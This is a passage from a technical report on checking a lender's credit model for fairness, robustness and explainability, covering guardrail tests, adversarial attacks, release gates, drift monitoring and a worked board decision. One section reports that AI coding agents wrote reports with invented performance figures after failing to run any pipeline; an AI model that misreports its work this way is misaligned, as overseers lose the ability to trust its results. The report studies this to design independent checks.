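The last setting can't occur in a deployed system, because an attacker wouldn't send the undisguised request along with the disguised one. It can arise when test software stores both versions and passes the wrong one to the guardrail. A lender that relied on the 99% figure would badly overestimate how well the guardrail it had bought works.

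The share still doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevents, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. To measure that, the lender should run the same attacks with and without the guardrail. It also needs the refusal rate on ordinary questions, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have a perfect safety score. The lender should also test the guardrail with an adaptive attack, as it should any other defence.

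### Image inputs

A model that accepts images brings back the pixel budget. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack two open models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker knew each model's parameters and could change the image but not the question. The table shows accuracy on samples of 500 questions:

| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
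|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues point out that Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA at the larger budgets. This is poor evidence that Llama is more robust, because it was already getting most questions wrong and so had less accuracy to lose. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for the same model on the full set of questions, and Fox and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to their own set-up, such as the format of the prompt.

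The attack was probably weak as well. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 37.4% as the attack budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255, when a larger budget should only have lowered it. Sampling error could explain some of the rise. At 255/255 the attacker could replace the entire picture, yet LLaVA answered half the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but PGD took at most 30 steps, and a longer search might have found more failures. A lender planning to use such a model to read photographed payslips should first reproduce its published accuracy on unaltered images, then repeat the attack with more steps.

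## Building the checks into training and deployment

The lender retrains its loan model several times a year, and each new version needs the same checks as the one it replaces. A pipeline can run most of them automatically. The table shows where each check belongs and roughly what resources it needs for a model of this size.

| Stage | Checks | What they need | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Missing values, group sizes, repayment rates by group, leaked answers | Group membership, and someone who knows how staff fill in each column | Seconds, plus staff time when a data source changes |
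| Model selection | Fairness gaps, a quick attack and attributions for each candidate | Validation data, kept apart from the training data | Minutes per candidate |
| Release gate | The measures named in the lender's claims, with intervals | Test data that the developers haven't used | Minutes, plus any review |
| Packaged model | The same measures, run through the live software | A private copy of the live service | About an hour |
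| Monitoring | Approval rates, changes in applicants and, later, repayment | Live decisions linked to group membership | Little per month, for as long as the model runs |

### Data checks and model selection

Data checks come first because some faults, such as data leaks, make every later result look better. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one of Fairlearn's correction methods in eight evaluations and, in three of them, had to remove features that gave away the answer. One such feature, in a model meant to predict income, was a family's income relative to the poverty line.

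Developers then compare candidate models on the validation data. They can run the fast checks on every candidate and the slow ones, such as a long adversarial attack, only on the last two or three.

Any correction also happens at this stage, and its effect can depend on which records are used to make it. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer gives each group its own threshold to narrow the gap between groups. In two of Narla's evaluations, it instead widened the gap in a random forest's selection rates, from 0.24 to 0.36 and from 0.09 to 0.25. The random forest had nearly memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records didn't suit new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on held-out records, the gaps fell to 0.01 and 0.04. For the two other types of model, held-out records gave smaller improvements than training records did.

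A pipeline shouldn't apply such a correction automatically. When the original gap was below 0.05, the correction widened it in three of four cases. When the gap was above 0.2, the correction narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases, or 13 of 14 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records.

### A release gate for the lender

This gate tests the claim that the model approves women at a rate no more than 6 percentage points below men's:

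```
gap    = approval_rate(men) - approval_rate(women)
margin = 1.96 * standard_error(gap)

if count(men) < 500 or count(women) < 500:  REVIEW   # too little data
else if gap > 0.06:                         BLOCK
else if gap + margin > 0.06:                REVIEW   # too close to call
else:                                       PASS
```

The size rule comes first so that a large gap in a tiny group leads to a review instead of a block. At 500 people per group, the margin of error is about 6 points, so with fewer people even a model that approved men and women equally often couldn't pass.

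The lender's gap is 5 points, plus or minus 3.1, so the upper end of the interval exceeds the limit and the model goes to review. The lender would need about 38,000 applications for a 5-point gap to pass.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, has the same three outcomes and also sends inconclusive results to a person. The model cannot be released until the review is finished.

The same structure can work for the robustness claim. Suppose 96% of 1,000 rightly refused applicants would still be refused after overstating their income. The lower end of the interval is 94.8%, below the 95% that the lender claims, so this result also goes to review. For attributions, the gate can trigger a review whenever one of the top five features is not on an agreed list.

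Teams can use ready-made pre-deployment checks, but they need to review the default settings. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a check that tests a model on every measure and every "slice", or subgroup, that the user lists. If the user lists no slices, it tests only overall performance. A team could therefore get the "validation_ok" result that TensorFlow's *model validations* describes without comparing the model's performance for men and women.

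### Testing the model as applicants will meet it

New faults can appear when a model that has passed the pre-deployment checks is moved into the software that serves applicants. Suppose the training data contain annual income, but the website asks for monthly income and nobody converts it. Every applicant then seems to earn a twelfth of her real income. Stored test records won't reveal this, because they already contain annual figures. The lender has to enter some test applications through the actual form and compare the scores with those from the training environment.

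The test copy should use the same hardware and number format as the live service, since rounding can change borderline decisions. It should also handle randomness the same way. Narla found that ThresholdOptimizer in Fairlearn 0.13.0 gave different results on identical runs. For some scores it approves people with a certain probability, and the user has to set the seed for these random draws separately from the model's seed.

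Fixing ThresholdOptimizer's random seed makes the test repeatable but can create a fault in the live service. A test that scores 4,000 records in one call uses 4,000 random numbers. If the live service scores one applicant per call and resets the same seed each time, every applicant gets the same random number. Applicants in the same group with the same borderline score are then all approved or all refused, and the approval rates no longer match the tested ones. ThresholdOptimizer also needs each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which the lender may not have or may not legally be able to use.

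### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

After release, the lender knows its approval rates the same day, but it may wait a year to learn which approved applicants defaulted. Missed payments in the first three months are an earlier sign, provided the lender has checked on past loans that they predict default equally well for each group. To learn whether refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender could approve a small random share of them, but this would be expensive, since 87% of those refused in the earlier example would have defaulted.

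Changes in the applicants show up sooner. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of applicants in the training data earned under €20,000 and 50% of this month's applicants do, the statistic for income is at least 0.20. A change like this weakens the argument that the old test records resemble current applicants, but it doesn't prove that the model has become unfair.

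The length of the monitoring window determines how small a gap the lender can detect. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives the example of recalculating a bias measure every two days and raising an alert if it leaves a range of −0.1 to 0.1. If 12,000 men and 10,000 women apply to the lender each year, it receives about 120 applications every two days, which gives a margin of error of 18 points. Narla notes that Amazon's service alerts only when the confidence interval falls entirely outside the range, so the measured gap would have to exceed 28 points. With a monthly window, the margin of error is about 4.5 points.

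Narla proposes a method called CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. The monitor ignores gaps up to 0.11, adds any excess above that to a running total, and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A gap that stays at 0.13 adds 0.02 per window, so it triggers an alert in the sixth window, although no single window looks alarming.

Narla ran the monitor on 21 corrected models with simulated drift. It flagged nine within two steps of release because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five more after the drift began and never flagged the other seven. One of those seven had a gap that drifted to nearly 0.13, but too late for the excess to build up. Narla set the amount of drift in advance as a share of each model's correction, so the results don't show how often real models drift.

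### A gate tested on heart-disease data

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a pipeline that combines several of these stages. The models predict heart disease, and the main dataset has 303 patients. The pipeline blocks release if either the gap in selection rates between men and women or the equalized odds difference exceeds 0.05 on the validation data. It stores SHAP explanations with each model and retrains the model if the KS statistic exceeds 0.20 over 30 days.

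The first model had a selection-rate gap of 0.31. Giving some training records more weight cut the gap to 0.04, but accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. On another dataset, with 70,000 records, the models passed without correction. The fairness audit took 41 seconds per run, the SHAP explanations 125 seconds and the drift check 33 seconds. The total computing time of just over three minutes is too short to justify skipping these checks.

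The fairness results are much less convincing because the validation data were only 20% of the records, or about 61 patients. Even if half were women, a gap measured on so few people would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, and the paper gives no intervals for the gaps. The lender's gate would have returned "too little data" for a sample this small.

The choice of measure is also doubtful for a diagnosis. The first model's equalized odds difference was zero. When error rates are equal, the selection-rate gap is:

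Gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

TPR − FPR can't exceed 1, so a gap of 0.31 means that heart disease was at least 31 percentage points more common in one sex, and even a model that diagnosed every patient correctly would have failed this gate.

The same formula casts doubt on the corrected model's figures. Its error rates differed by at most 3 points between the sexes and its selection rates by 4, so its TPR could exceed its FPR by only about 0.07 / 0.31, or 23 points. Nearly half of the patients in this dataset have heart disease, so a model this weak would diagnose only about two-thirds of all patients correctly, not the reported 86%. Some of the figures may come from different records.

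Hossain and colleagues compared only men and women, ran no adversarial attacks, and simulated their 30 days of drift monitoring. They also report a production gap of 0.07 as compliant although their limit is 0.05, and an automated limit is of little use if nobody acts when the model exceeds it.

### Gates, reports and repeated attempts

Hossain and colleagues contrast their gate with AIF360, which produces results for people to read. A busy team could ignore a report but not a blocked release. However, a gate can only detect problems that someone has already defined a way to measure.

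One of Narla's lending models shows what an automated gate can miss. It predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.78 times as often as for the richest quarter. After correction the ratio was 0.97, which would pass almost any gate. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% overall before correction, when only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in how the software chose thresholds, not from the fairness correction. Anyone who read these rates would have stopped the release. The gate should produce a short report with the raw counts for each group, and someone at the lender should read it even when the model passes.

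A pass also becomes weaker evidence each time developers try again. Suppose a gate has a limit of 6 points and no interval, and a model's true gap is 7 points. With the lender's 4,000 test records, the measured gap will be 6 or less about 26% of the time. If the developers submit ten equally unfair versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95%. Versions tested on the same records tend to have similar errors, which lowers this figure. But developers also learn which changes reduce the gap on those records, and these changes may not reduce it for next year's applicants.

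The interval in the lender's gate lets a model with a true gap of 7 points pass only about 0.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is about 5%. Hossain and colleagues' pipeline has no such protection. It retrains automatically when a model fails, so it could keep producing models until one passed by luck on the same 61 patients.

The lender can also limit what developers learn from each attempt by withholding the test records and telling them only the outcome. It can record how many versions they submit. With 22,000 applicants a year, it can build a new test set for approval rates every quarter. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) also proposes setting the limits in advance and requiring a documented reason for any later change, though this proposal has no experimental results yet.

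An outside auditor has a related problem, because the lender can change its model after the audit. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies how to check for equal selection rates despite such changes. Some updates don't affect the audit's result. For example, an updated model might approve different people but the same share of each group as before.

### How practitioners and AI agents use the toolkits

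*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* describes an observational study in which 11 people from industry tried AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time. They were asked to predict which Portuguese school students needed extra tutoring. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular measure or sensitive feature.

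The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the problem. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. Nine participants considered sex a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered whether other features might act as proxies for the sensitive ones.

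The participants had about an hour and no colleagues to consult, so they may work more carefully in their jobs. But in the accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution at work too.

Since people copy examples, the lender should write a good one, such as a shared template that already contains the agreed measure, groups and limit. The template could also load gender from a separate table that the training code can't read, so that developers can remove gender from the model and still run the fairness check. Ten of the 11 participants said they would adopt a toolkit only if it fitted easily into their existing pipeline, and a template would help with that too.

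AI agents now write many pipelines, and they can make similar mistakes. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested two agents, AIDE and MLZero, on building skin-cancer classifiers. Each agent ran seven times on each of four versions of the instructions, which ranged from one that didn't mention fairness to one that suggested specific techniques.

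With the most detailed instructions, all seven of AIDE's pipelines measured fairness across skin tones and tried to improve it, but none read the skin-tone column when AIDE was asked only to "be fair towards skin tone". Even with the detailed instructions, MLZero added explicit corrections for skin tone in only two of seven runs.

The added code didn't help. Many of the pipelines gave more weight to under-represented skin tones, but for the darkest skin their performance was often close to random guessing. The agents' pipelines were also less accurate than both a panel of dermatologists and pipelines written by experts. The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, and current models would probably do much better.

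Because of a software fault, some AIDE runs finished without successfully executing any pipeline, yet the agent still wrote reports with invented performance figures. Whichever language model an agent uses, the lender's gate should therefore load the model under review and calculate every measure itself, and never accept numbers from the builder's report. The agents also tried up to 20 steps per run, guided by results on held-out data, so an agent with access to the final test set could quickly overfit to it.

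### Toolkits as dependencies

A pipeline that runs for years depends on other people's software. Owotogbe and colleagues checked 28 robustness tools on 21 January 2026 and counted a tool as active if anyone had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of one had made it read-only.

| Tool | Status | Last change | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
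| ART | Active | 2025 | 5,784 |
| CleverHans | Inactive | 2023 | 6,402 |
| Foolbox | Inactive | 2024 | 2,936 |
| AutoAttack | Inactive | 2023 | 733 |

Stars, which users give to projects they like, are a poor guide to maintenance, since CleverHans had the most of any tool in the study. The paper reports a median of 3.4 years from a project's first change to inactivity, though it gives 2.9 years in one passage.

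An inactive library may still work. Researchers can compare AutoAttack results from different years partly because the set of attacks stays the same. But updates to the software an old library depends on, such as PyTorch, may stop it from running or, worse, change its results without an error message. An inactive library also won't include newer attacks. Active maintenance doesn't guarantee good results, because implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength.

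The lender can test a library by running it on a problem with a known answer. For the linear fraud model in earlier sections, the smallest successful change is 0.086, so an attack should fail at a budget of 0.08 and succeed at 0.09. A fairness library should return an equalized odds difference of 0.114 for the two groups of 1,000 applicants. These tests take seconds, and the pipeline can run them whenever anyone updates a library.

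Fairness tools have a similar record. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) classified 32% of 61 tools as active and found that 53% became inactive within three years. Projects backed by companies or other non-academic organisations were the most stable. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) also classified 32% of its 62 tools as active, using a one-year rule. The second result adds little independent support, because the same research group collected both sets of tools in much the same way.

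Paid hosted services can also have this problem. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, although existing customers can keep using it.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact tool behind each robustness result, and the same applies to fairness and attributions. For the lender, a useful record would contain:

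| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Library | Name, source address, and release or commit number |
| Environment | Versions of Python, the machine-learning framework and other dependencies; hardware and number format |
| Fairness settings | Measure, formula, groups, limit and minimum group size |
| Attribution settings | Method, background data, output scale and number of features |
| Attack settings | Budget, loss, steps, restarts and permitted changes |
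| Random seeds | One for training, and any that the toolkit uses separately |
| Test data | An identifier for the exact records, and how many versions developers have tested on them |
| Maintenance | Active or inactive, with the date and the rule used |

The lender should also save the whole software environment, so that someone can rerun a check after the library has changed or disappeared. Narla fixed the version of every library, reran the experiments in a fresh environment and got exactly the same value for every reported measure.

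## Combining the results into a release decision

The lender now has fairness gaps, attributions and a robustness figure for its model. It can't judge these results separately, because a change that improves one can make another worse or out of date.

### How the three properties affect one another

Adversarial training raises average robustness, but it helps with some kinds of input much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Under attack it recognised 67% of the automobiles but only 17% of the cats, compared with 93% and 65% on unaltered photographs. An earlier version of the paper (2020) reports that the method improved robustness least, and reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs most, for classes that were already hard to recognise. According to *Robustness May Be at Odds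 with Fairness* (2020), ordinary training also leaves gaps between classes, and adversarial training tends to widen them.

Cats remain a weak point in later models. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated a certified robustness score for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models, and cats had the lowest score in 13 of them. The paper also concludes that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the gap between the best and worst class scores tends to grow. That conclusion depends on using the absolute gap, since relative to the average score, the gap is smaller in the model the paper calls least fair than in the one it calls most fair. Class scores run from 0.05 to 0.16 in the most fair model and from 0.22 to 0.65 in the least fair, so the least fair model's worst class scores higher than the most fair model's best. The two models also have almost the same accuracy under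 attack on RobustBench (73.7% and 72.9%), so the scores may partly reflect how confident each model is.

Some training methods narrow these gaps. The one in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) made the cat and deer classes much harder to attack, but did slightly worse on some of the strongest classes.

The lender has to compare groups of people, rather than categories that a model predicts, such as cats and automobiles. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) compares groups of people using census records of 45,222 people and models that predict who earns more than $50,000. Rivas and Frank trained each model in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The table gives the averages for logistic regression over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average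 of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with fairness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, no attack | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy under attack | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Selection rate, men minus women | 19.0 points | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |
| True positive rate, men minus women | 12.2 points | 17.3 points | −3.0 points |

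Adversarial training made the model much more resistant to attack but left the selection gap almost unchanged. It may also have widened the gap in true positive rates, though that gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. The fairness limit halved the selection gap, mostly by selecting fewer men. Men's selection rate fell by 8.4 points, while women's rose by 0.95. With the strictest limit, the selection gap under attack almost disappeared, but women's true positive rate was 20 points higher than men's, and balanced accuracy fell to 59%.

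Accuracy under attack also fell from 71.9% to 67.3% when Rivas and Frank added the fairness limit. Accuracy without an attack fell by about as much, so the model hadn't become easier to fool. They didn't test the fairness limit with ordinary training, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training contributed to the reversal in true positive rates. The attack was also unrealistic because it could change people's ages and a statistical weight that the census attaches to each record.

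Fairness corrections can change feature attributions too. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) applied Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method to four types of model on three datasets: urinary infections in children, bleeding in heart patients, and COMPAS. They ranked the features by average SHAP value before and after the correction. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.61 to 0.96, where 1 means the ranking did not change.

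The infection data have seven features, so a correlation of 0.96 means two neighbouring features swapped places. If the top feature fell to fifth place and the next four each moved up one, the correlation would be 0.64. The lowest correlation, 0.61, came from a neural network that detected about 1% of infections after the correction, compared with 52% before.

Anderson and Visweswaran also mark some rankings as significantly different when their test only failed to show that they were similar. With seven features, they did so even at a correlation of 0.93. They don't report how much retraining the same model without a correction changes the rankings, so retraining alone may explain part of the change they found.

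*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that correcting a model for bias spread the contributions over more features and occasionally reversed the sign of a feature's contribution. A lender that corrects its model therefore can't keep using the old list of reasons for refusals. It should also check the new attributions separately for small groups, because *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that LIME's results can vary more for people whose records resemble few others in the data.

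### Combining several defences

The main recent study of combined defences is *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers surveyed 35 published methods that protect a model's robustness, privacy, fairness or ownership, or explain its outputs. Eleven had no public code, four worked only on tabular data, and six had faults the team couldn't repair. The team built 11 of the remaining 14 into its software and tried more than 700 combinations on one small image classifier, ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10.

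They counted a combination as conflicting if any measure became worse by more than 2%. Of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier research, eight conflicted, including all five that involved adversarial training. The table shows some of their results:

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, then SHAP | Conflict, mainly because the explanations became less accurate |
| A hidden ownership mark in the training data, then adversarial training | Conflict |
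| Adversarial training, then removal of suspect neurons | Conflict |
| Removal of unusual training records, then adversarial training | Both measures improved |
| Training that protects privacy, then SHAP | No conflict |

The conflict with SHAP matters most to someone running the checks in this report. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, suggested that robustness and transparency might go together, because adversarially trained models have gradients that people can interpret. Both findings could be right, since a gradient can look sensible to a person while SHAP's estimates for the same model become less accurate. An earlier study that predicted no conflict also used a different attribution method, different images and a simpler network.

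When another defence followed, removing unusual records before adding the ownership mark generally worked better than removing them afterwards.

Some of the milder conflicts may be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues accepted that a method worked if it came within 3% of its published result, because repeated training runs commonly differ by that much, but they counted a change of just over 2% as a conflict. The study is also of little direct use for lending. The team left out four of its five fairness methods because they worked only on tabular data, and the fifth doesn't appear in any published results for combinations. The lender should therefore test its own finished combination, with the steps in the order it will use.

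### One report or one score

A single report that lists the model version for each result will show whether the fairness and security teams tested different versions. A blank entry shows that someone skipped a check. Singapore's AI Verify produces this kind of record, with technical results alongside process checks.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, argue for measuring trustworthiness as a whole. Ethical guidelines cover many principles but don't include methods for measuring them, while most tools measure only one or two. Organisations often fill the gap with self-assessments, whose results depend on who answers the questions. A fixed calculation makes the result depend less on the respondent, but someone still has to choose its inputs and their weights.

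Averaging results into a single score can hide a failure. *RAISE* (Nguyen and Do, 2025) combines 21 measures into scores for explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, then averages the four into a "Responsibility Score". On hospital data about diabetes, a simple neural network scored 0.88 out of 1 overall. Its explanations scored only 0.07 for stability, so small changes to a patient's record could change the explanation a lot. Stability makes up one-sixteenth of the total, so a perfect stability score would have raised the overall score by only 0.06.

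The choice of categories can also change how the models rank. On German credit data, a transformer had the best fairness score of three models but the lowest overall score, because it used far more computing power. Without the sustainability category, it would have come second. Nguyen and Do consider the four separate scores more useful than the average. But a separate score can also be misleading, because their measure of accuracy under attack relies on FGSM, a weak one-step attack.

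Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues (2025) presented a broader tool in *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* at AIES, a conference on AI ethics. Its dashboard shows bias, fairness, explanations and robustness next to questionnaire answers about documentation and oversight. They tried it on the same German data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants.

One of their corrections, meant to equalise error rates between applicants under 25 and older ones, increased the gap in those rates (the equalized odds difference) from 27.4 to 29.5 points. It also cut the gap in selection rates from 12.4 to 0.4 points. The tool's combined bias measure still improved from 7.25% to 3.66%, because it weights the selection gap at 0.32 and equalized odds at only 0.12. The paper's formula has three more terms, but the two weighted gaps alone add up to every published score, so the other terms seem to be missing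 from the calculation.

The robustness figure has a different problem. It divides a model's performance under attack by its normal performance. Performance here means the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that does no better than guessing under attack would still get a robustness figure of at least 50%.

| Model | Normal | Under attack | Ratio |
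|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 66.0% | 51.0% | 77% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 60.3% | 67% |

The decision tree has the highest ratio of the five models tested, and Teixeira and colleagues report it as the most robust. But it performed worst of the five both with and without an attack, and under attack it did little better than guessing. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that weak models can get high ratios but expect developers to reject such models earlier.

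The lender should have one report but no overall score. Each claim needs its own limit, and a good result for one claim shouldn't make up for a failure on another.

### A release decision for the lender

Suppose the lender has a new model built from decision trees. All the figures in this example are invented. Group A has the same counts as the 1,000 applicants in the earlier fairness example, but group B now has only 200 applicants. The model approves 48 of group B's 60 repayers and 12 of its 140 defaulters. The lender set its limits before the tests and has these results:

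| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The lender can justify the difference in approval rates | 50% of group A and 30% of group B approved; ratio 0.60 (interval 0.48 to 0.75) | A judgement by the board |
| The model approves repayers equally often in both groups, to within 5 points | 80% in each group; gap of 0, plus or minus 11 points | More applicants with known outcomes |
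| Refusals depend mainly on applicants' finances | For refused applicants in group B, postcode ranks first with interventional SHAP and sixth with conditional SHAP | A model trained without postcode |
| At least 95% of rightly refused applicants would still be refused after overstating their income by up to 10% | 96%, from one HopSkipJump attack | A test of every possible income |

The evidence already supports some narrower statements, but none of them is enough for a release. The approval ratio is below four-fifths, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Postcode's interventional value isn't zero, so the model uses postcode. One attack failed against 96% of the applicants.

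#### The tests that take a day

The lender runs the easiest tests first. It retrains the model without postcode and finds that the new version approves two more people in group B, both of whom repaid. All the other counts stay the same. Postcode was therefore not the main cause of the gap in approval rates, and on these records it wasn't improving the decisions either. The lender drops postcode, which raises the approval ratio to 0.62, and repeats all the other checks.

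The lender then tests the robustness claim by trying every income that could change the score, up to 10% above the applicant's real one, which is possible because the model is tree-based. Of 528 rightly refused applicants, 465 (88%) stay refused whichever of these incomes they give, so the claim of 95% is false. The HopSkipJump attack still gives a figure of 507 (96%) for the new version, so it missed 42 applicants who could have lied successfully.

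#### The test that costs too much

More data could settle whether the model recognises repayers equally well in both groups. To narrow the margin from 11 points to 5, the lender would need about 4.6 times as many applicants. It would have to lend to another 4,300 people, including about 2,300 whom the model would refuse. If those 2,300 resembled the refused applicants in the first trial, about 1,900 of them would default. The board decides that this would cost too much and leave too many people in debt.

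The best argument for accepting a ratio of 0.62 is that even a perfect model would have a ratio of 0.60, because fewer people in group B would repay. But the argument is much weaker if the model rejects reliable borrowers more often in group B, and a sample of 60 repayers can't rule that out, which makes the board's judgement harder. The lender's lawyers also have to advise on whether the difference is lawful, which no toolkit can decide.

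#### The decision

The board rejects a full release. It approves a 12-month trial for loans of up to €3,000, on five conditions:

1. The lender uses the version without postcode and repeats the checks on the packaged software.
2. An applicant must send a payslip if the model would have refused them at an income 10% lower than the one they gave.
3. Staff review every refusal before the applicant receives it. If they overturn a share of refusals in one group that is more than 5 points higher than in the other, the lender investigates before continuing.
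4. Letters of refusal give a reason only if the lender has changed that fact, run the model again and seen the score rise. The SHAP ranking can suggest which facts to try.
5. Approval ends after 12 months unless the board renews it. By then the board must have early repayment figures for both groups and a written recommendation on whether to pay for a larger trial.

The payslip rule deals with the failed robustness claim by requiring an applicant who lies about income to forge a document. Staff review gives refused borrowers some protection while the fairness question remains open. It also introduces the reviewers' own biases, so the lender has to count their decisions by group as well.

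The lender should wait until it can support all four claims if the delay would harm no one. But if its current method is less accurate or less fair than the model, waiting harms applicants too. The board should therefore see the same four results for the current method before it votes.

### A record that another person can rerun

A reviewer who joins the lender next year should be able to find out why the board approved the trial and repeat the calculations. The list of software versions and settings from the previous section is only part of what she needs:

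| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact file, and the software that turns its score into a decision |
| Claims | The wording, measure and limit for each, with the date on which the lender set them |
| Test data | The exact records, how the lender collected them, and the raw counts for each group |
| Checks | The code and settings, with the expected result of each run |
| Rejected results | The version with postcode, the 96% robustness figure, and why the lender replaced them |
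| Judgements | Who accepted the ratio of 0.62, their reasons, and any objections |
| Conditions | A named person and a deadline for each, and what would stop the trial |
| Reruns | Who repeated the checks, when, and what differed |

The rejected results are the easiest to leave out. Without them, the reviewer wouldn't know that one attack had already produced a misleading pass, and she might accept the same attack as a test of the next model.

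Sharma and colleagues keep a similar "reproduction record" for each method in Landseer. It lists what the original paper reported, whether the code still gives that result, and which files the code needs and produces. They run each method alone before combining it with others, so that they don't mistake a broken method for a conflict between methods. The lender can likewise state how closely a rerun must match the original results. Approval counts should be identical on the same hardware, while a sampled attribution may vary within a stated margin.

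The EU AI Act will require part of this record. Teixeira and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk systems must describe their measures in the technical documentation and justify them for the specific system. A regulator will need those reasons to judge the lender's choice. Test records contain personal data, so an outside reviewer may have to rerun the checks on the lender's computers.

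#### Who should be independent

Developers can run every check themselves during their work, but other people should do four jobs before a release:

- **Keeping the final test data.** Whoever holds the data tells developers only the outcome of each test.
- **Attacking the model.** The attacker needs full access to the model and enough time for an adaptive attack.
- **Rerunning the checks.** This person starts from the written record, without help from the developers, because any question they have to ask reveals a gap in it.
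- **Deciding on release.** The people who decide shouldn't depend on the launch for a bonus or report to the manager who promised the date.

At a small lender, one person in the risk department could keep the data and rerun the checks, and an outside specialist could carry out the attack. A larger lender, or one whose mistakes could do more harm, should also pay for a full outside review. The reviewer's fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the contract should let the reviewer send the findings directly to the board.

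An organisation gets full marks on Teixeira and colleagues' questionnaire if it allows both internal and third-party committees to audit a system and has a way to correct mistakes. But the organisation fills in the questionnaire itself, so an outside reviewer should ask to see the audits.
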